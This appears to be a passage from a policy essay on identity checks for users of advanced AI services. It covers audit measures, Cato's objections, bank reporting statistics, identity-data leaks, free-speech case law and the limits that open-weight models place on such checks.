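A list of routes should include every way of getting access, not just the ones on the application page. If attackers can get in half the time by buying an approved account, the scheme can't stop more than half of them, however good its document check is. Account recovery, resellers and cloud platforms need the same attention.

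### What an auditor should ask for

The number of people a provider has verified says little about safety, because it includes any impostors who passed. An auditor should ask for these measures separately for each tier:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covert testers stopped on each route | Independent testers with invented people and institutions | Attackers have an easy way in |
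| Number of approvals by each route | Provider's records | A sudden rise may mean that fraudsters have found a weak route |
| Honest applicants refused at first and after help, by demographic group | Volunteers who are known to be genuine | The check excludes people unfairly |
| Share of accounts in someone else's hands | Repeat selfies from a random sample of users | Login protection is weak or users are selling access |
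| Time to cut off a stolen or former employee's account | Timed drills that include open sessions and API keys | A thief can keep working after discovery |
| Share of monitoring alarms that prove correct | Human review of a random sample | Monitoring is burdening honest users |
| Share of appeals that succeed, and time to a decision | Appeal records | Original decisions are careless or corrections are slow |
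| Share of restricted requests traceable to a named person | A random sample, including requests through resellers | Investigators would have no one to question |

The covert tests need enough attempts to be informative. If 30 testers try a route and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 10 per cent, because at that rate all 30 would fail roughly 4 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>). To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 attempts without a success. A provider may have only a few dozen fourth-tier applicants, so its auditor should combine tests with a close review of every real approval.

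Testers should also vary who they pretend to be. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project planned for 2024 and 2025, aimed to test suppliers with different kinds of customers and sequences, and to examine how the suppliers followed up. Testers of AI services could pose as a new consultancy, a former hospital employee or a researcher at a small institution. They should stop once they gain access, or ask only a harmless question agreed in advance, much as GAO refused delivery of the radioactive material it had ordered.

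A regulator could set targets for the whole industry. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, which discourages suppliers from meeting the targets by refusing everyone. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, even a 90 per cent target would be too low if attackers could find the remaining providers.

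Monrad and colleagues therefore want published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. An AI auditor should likewise give the regulator the results for each route but delay publishing them until the provider has fixed the weak routes. Rates of wrongful refusal and successful appeal are much less useful to an attacker, so the provider can publish them immediately.

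The rule should also specify what happens after a failed test. GAO's recommendation on licence checks was still open more than three and a half years after its investigators bought the material. An AI rule could require the provider to close any route to the fourth tier that fails a test within a day of the failure, review everyone who had used it, and reopen it only after a new covert test.

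## The case against broad checks

A scheme that passes every audit may still do more harm to honest users than it prevents. In November 2026 the Cato Institute argued that broad KYC rules for AI deserve great scepticism because the case for them rests on false premises.

### Eight premises

According to Cato, anyone who wants such a rule has to believe all of the following:

1. People are generally free to do business and to keep whatever records they choose.
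2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.
3. Other ways of reducing that risk are missing or inadequate.
4. Reducing it requires knowing more about the customer.
5. It is possible to detect precisely when a customer makes a risky transaction.
6. The checks won't gather unnecessary information, or nobody will misuse it.
7. Detecting illegal transactions will lead to enforcement.
8. Enforcement will serve the common interest.

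Cato starts from the freedom to do business, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to require identity checks. Supporters of checks can accept that burden and point out that governments already restrict sales of explosive ingredients and advanced chips, because one buyer can harm many people who had no part in the sale.

On the second premise, Cato doubts that anyone can separate risky security work from routine work. It imagines a law that makes AI companies monitor customers who do "cyber-related activity", a phrase that could cover penetration testing, vulnerability research and routine patching. Companies facing penalties would flag every borderline case, and some customers would leave security work altogether. This is a good reason to keep that phrase out of a law, but a weaker objection to a rule that lists specific outputs, such as working exploits, and exempts patching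 by name. OpenAI already draws similar lines between its Daybreak levels, though its systems will sometimes misjudge a request.

Cato wants governments to test higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice before requiring identity checks. Better security is the most promising of these, because a hospital that closes its exposed services is safer from every attacker, whichever model they use. Higher penalties, like an oath, don't reach an operator working for a foreign state. But a government can pursue all three while it requires checks, and waiting for the results would be dangerous in biology, where a single failure could start a pandemic.

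Cato's commentary attacks the fifth premise with its example of the hospital team and the ransomware crew who send the same request. It argues that if AI companies rely on what users say about themselves, honest firms will tell the truth, criminals will imitate them, and the rule will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This is true of any check that relies only on the user's word, such as New York's proposed oath. The objection is weaker when the provider gets evidence from another source, such as a phone call to the hospital, though a well-funded liar may still get through.

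Cato also expects evasion. Some bank customers split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, and AI users could similarly spread a task across accounts, providers or models that run on their own hardware. Banks can notice split deposits because the customer is still using banks. Anthony's (2026) testimony to Congress, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, lists amounts below the threshold among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports. But a person who switches to a model on their own computer leaves no pattern for any provider to notice.

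Cato's doubts about enforcement are a serious objection to the third tier of the example scheme, where checks work mainly through deterrence and tracing. US subpoenas have little force in some countries, and understaffed agencies may prefer easy cases against start-ups. The doubts apply less to the fourth tier, because the provider only has to refuse access and doesn't need a court to do so.

The public benefit of enforcement depends partly on who pays for it. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it studied and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Cato fears that large AI companies would gain a similar advantage. A rule could reduce that advantage by covering only providers of the most capable models, though those providers' small customers would still have paperwork to complete.

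### What the bank figures count

Cato's main evidence on the fourth premise, that knowing more about customers reduces crime, comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Cato says that in a single year, banks and other institutions spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service.

The figures come from *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), a blog post by Cato research fellow Nicholas Anthony. The number of reports is accurate. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, and smaller numbers of other kinds. About three quarters of the reports therefore record only that someone made a large cash transaction.

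The 275 is an estimate. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations it opened that year began with a report under the Act. Anthony had no total for the year, so he averaged earlier years to get 2,631. But 11.7 per cent of 2,631 is about 308. His figure matches the data only after a further step:

2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275.

The last number is the share of those cases that began with a suspicious activity report, so Anthony seems to have left out cases that began with a cash report or another filing.

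That error changes little. A bigger problem is that the figure of 275 covers only one agency, and only cases that began with a report. In 88.6 per cent of the investigations the IRS opened, the main subject had at least one report on file. The IRS (2026) also says it searched the reports in 94 per cent of its cases. FinCEN also counts 5,957 FBI arrests and 2,795 convictions of people tied to reports.

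Anthony replies that investigators mostly use the reports after they have noticed a crime, when they could seek the records with a warrant. A report on file also doesn't prove that investigators needed it. Official figures support his argument that the reporting is wasteful. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police and other agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports filed each year by at least 90 per cent.

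The $59 billion estimate comes from *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), a Forrester Consulting study commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada and multiplied the average cost they reported by the number of institutions. This method probably overstates the total, because every institution in the sample had at least 100 employees and 62 per cent had assets of $10 billion or more. Anthony thinks the figure is too low, because it omits what customers lost when banks dropped them to save on compliance. The estimate covers all work against financial crime, including identity verification. At the 11 banks that GAO studied, which were not a representative sample, verifying customers' identity made up 29 per cent of compliance costs on average.

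The figures are therefore better evidence against mass reporting than against identifying customers. Anthony recounts that a former FinCEN director asked the FBI how it used the reports and learned that they were a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address, which Anthony compares to using a phone book. But investigators who have traced an attack to an AI account need this information. An AI rule could provide it while meeting Anthony's own conditions if it required providers to keep identity records and release them only under a warrant, with no routine reports to the government.

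The law should also specify what triggers any report, because officials can change a threshold quickly. Near the southern US border, FinCEN lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $200, and one small business expected its reports to rise from nine a week to 50,000. Courts in Texas and California blocked the order, according to Anthony, and FinCEN then issued another order that set a higher threshold but covered a much larger area.

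### Leaked documents and exposed code

The sixth premise, that nobody will misuse the information, is the hardest to defend. A security firm that describes its work to an AI provider may reveal its clients' unpatched flaws. Cato warns that these records, collected from thousands of firms, would give a thief or a rogue employee a searchable list of weak points.

Identity documents have already leaked. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of 5CA, a customer support contractor, and tried to extort money. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says about 70,000 users may have had photos of government documents exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

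The contractor held the photos because it reviewed users' appeals of decisions about their age. Appeals protect people whom software wrongly rejects, but they can also put documents into an ordinary support system, where more staff can see them and may forget to delete them.

A second incident involved Persona, the company that checks documents for Anthropic and verifies users for OpenAI. On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported finding readable Persona source code on the open internet. Gioino (2026) describes nearly 2,500 files, including code that uses facial recognition to check people against watchlists and code that screens them against lists of politically exposed persons, such as senior officials. vmfunc (2026), one of the three researchers, counts 269 kinds of check in *the watchers, pt. 2*.

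The files show what Persona's software can do, but not which checks a particular customer uses. Persona later said that no customer uses all 269 checks and that the files exposed no personal data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

Other suspicions rested on server names. The code was on a server called "onyx", also the name of a surveillance product that the US immigration agency ICE has used. The researchers acknowledged that the code mentioned neither the agency nor the product, and Persona says an engineer named the server after a Pokémon. Public certificate records also show that a server with "openai-watchlistdb" in its name had existed since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI disclosed any identity requirement. The records don't show whom the server screened or against what.

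According to The Blaze, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that OpenAI doesn't use Persona's biometrics for watchlists or its products for identifying politically exposed persons. His statement doesn't rule out a simple comparison of names with sanctions lists.

Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), replied more fully in *Post-incident review*. He writes that the code came from an isolated test system with no customer data, and that every user's browser already downloads the same code in a less readable form. Persona shut the server down within an hour of learning about the report. Harris also admits that the company had no clear policy on such files and gave engineers too much freedom on test systems. vmfunc accepts that an unassessed test system is less serious, but notes that nobody outside Persona can verify the internal screenshots the company supplied about the server's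 name.

The Discord incident shows that identity documents leak. The Persona incident exposed no documents, but it showed how little users know about what a verification company might check them against. A rule should require providers to publish every list and database they use.

Officials can also misuse records. Anthony told Congress that US police officers had used law enforcement databases to stalk former partners. He also described an employee of Russia's Anti-Corruption Foundation who lost access to banking in the United States after the Russian government labelled the foundation a terrorist group. An AI provider that screened users against every government's lists could exclude dissidents in the same way, so the rule should specify which lists apply.

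EFF raised related objections to the 2025 version of the GUARD Act. It argued that compulsory checks attract hackers and could link every conversation to a verified identity. It also argued that they shut out people who avoid identifying themselves, such as undocumented people and survivors of abuse, and favour the largest companies, which can best afford them. EFF concluded that no form of age verification is safe.

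These objections are strongest against checking every user. Checking the passport of an abuse survivor who asks a chatbot for legal advice would not reduce any danger, and the four-tier scheme would never require it. The objections are weaker against checks for restricted pathogen questions, which very few people outside laboratories need to ask.

### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

Early deletion limits what a thief can take. Song has said that Persona's maximum retention period is three years. If a provider checked 1,000 people a day and kept their documents that long, a thief could steal the documents of about 1.1 million people. Deleting them after 30 days would reduce that number to 30,000. Persona says its customers control deletion, so a rule should make the AI company responsible for deleting documents early.

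Separate custody applies the idea behind OpenAI's safety identifiers to the identity check. The verification company keeps the user's name and gives the AI provider only a random code, which the provider stores with the user's requests. Investigators with a court order could combine the two records, but a thief would have to break into both companies to do so.

| Record | Who holds it | When to delete it |
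|---|---|---|
| Image of the identity document | Verification company | 30 days after the decision, or when an appeal ends |
| Portrait for later selfie checks, top two tiers only | Verification company | When the account closes |
| Name, and the code that stands for it | Verification company | Two years after the account closes |
| Requests, stored under the code | AI provider | After 30 days, or a year for restricted requests |

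These periods are suggestions. The two-year period matches the Commerce Department's draft rule. Restricted requests need a period longer than 30 days because a hospital may not discover a break-in for months.

The separation is imperfect because an AI provider that takes card payments probably already knows its customers' names, and people often identify themselves in what they type. Mondaq's *Defending Human Agency In The Age Of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a "Zero-Knowledge Firewall", a mix of technical and legal measures meant to make it infeasible to keep records that tie chats to people. That would suit everyday use but not the third tier, which depends on tracing.

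Digital credentials that prove a single fact leave no passport image to steal. For people who have only a physical card, staff handling an appeal could inspect it on a live video call and record only the result. If Discord's contractor had done this, it would have had no stored appeal photos to lose.

### Speech and anonymous reading

In the United States, a company may choose to ask users for a passport, but a law requiring it to ask would have to withstand a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has often protected people who want to read or speak without identifying themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required people to return a card to the post office before receiving communist propaganda from abroad. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected anonymous campaign leaflets.

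In June 2025, however, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify that visitors are adults (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the power to demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

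This reasoning gives limited support to identity checks for chatbots, because most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for anyone to read. Courts have since disagreed about wider age checks. In November 2025, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while a challenge continued. A month later, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked a law requiring age checks in app stores, comparing it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door.

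None of these cases involved a check meant to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold at that stage that they do. A law that made everyone identify themselves before asking a chatbot anything would be hard to defend under the decisions above. A check limited to requests for working exploits would be easier to defend, since it burdens far less speech and addresses a specific harm.

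Even a lawful check can discourage legitimate questions. EFF (2025) gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to get abortion pills. Cato expects many security researchers, academics and journalists to stop asking how exploits work if they know companies are recording their questions for possible government review. It gives no figure, but the concern is reasonable. Explanations of known flaws should therefore stay in the first tier, under an account that needs no real name. The service should also warn users before a request enters a restricted category, so that nobody finds their name attached to a question they thought was anonymous.

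### Models that ask for nothing

An identity check on a hosted service doesn't affect people who run a model themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download them without proving who they are. In December 2026 the strongest open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, trail the strongest publicly available hosted models by some months.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models limits what a check on hosted services can achieve. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to write a certain kind of exploit on 1 January, and an open-weight model can do the same on 1 July. A perfect check would keep this ability from a ransomware crew for six months, after which the crew could download it. If both kinds of model keep improving at the same rate, the check will only ever restrict abilities that hosted models gained in the previous six months.

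A six-month delay before attackers have an equivalent model can be very useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix flaws first. The delay is less useful in biology because, although laboratories and DNA suppliers could use it to prepare, they can't remove people's vulnerability to a new virus with a software update.

For an attacker, the gap between closed and open-weight models may differ from the gap on capability tests. A criminal may prefer a slightly weaker open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards and get it to answer everything. But an amateur may lack the hardware or skill to run a large model. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, three Chinese AI companies got something from Claude that they couldn't get elsewhere. Distillation also narrows the gap, so identity checks that made distillation more expensive might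 keep open-weight models behind a little longer.

The cost formula for tiers can include this effect. If a share *q* of the attackers whom a check stops find an equally useful model elsewhere, the check is worthwhile only if

*m* × *s* × (1 − *q*) × *H* > *N* × *c*.

In the earlier example, the check paid for itself if an average attack would do more than $500,000 of damage. If 80 per cent of stopped attackers switched to another model, that figure would rise to $2.5 million. If all of them switched, no amount of damage would justify the check.

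Attackers can also switch to a hosted rival that doesn't check identity. A government can partly prevent this by applying the same rule to every provider above a certain capability level, but foreign services may remain out of reach. Honest customers may leave too, and the original provider then can't monitor their accounts for theft or misuse. A company is under the most pressure to drop checks when it is the only one to introduce them. Discord ended its trial of Persona soon after the February report, according to vmfunc.

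Cato does accept KYC when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Checks are useful there partly because those systems have the largest lead over anything an attacker can download. But Cato's exception would end when the company released the model to everyone, even though some of its dangerous abilities might still be months ahead of open-weight models. A regulator could instead compare each restricted ability with the best open-weight models every three months, and end the check once those models match it and are as easy to use.
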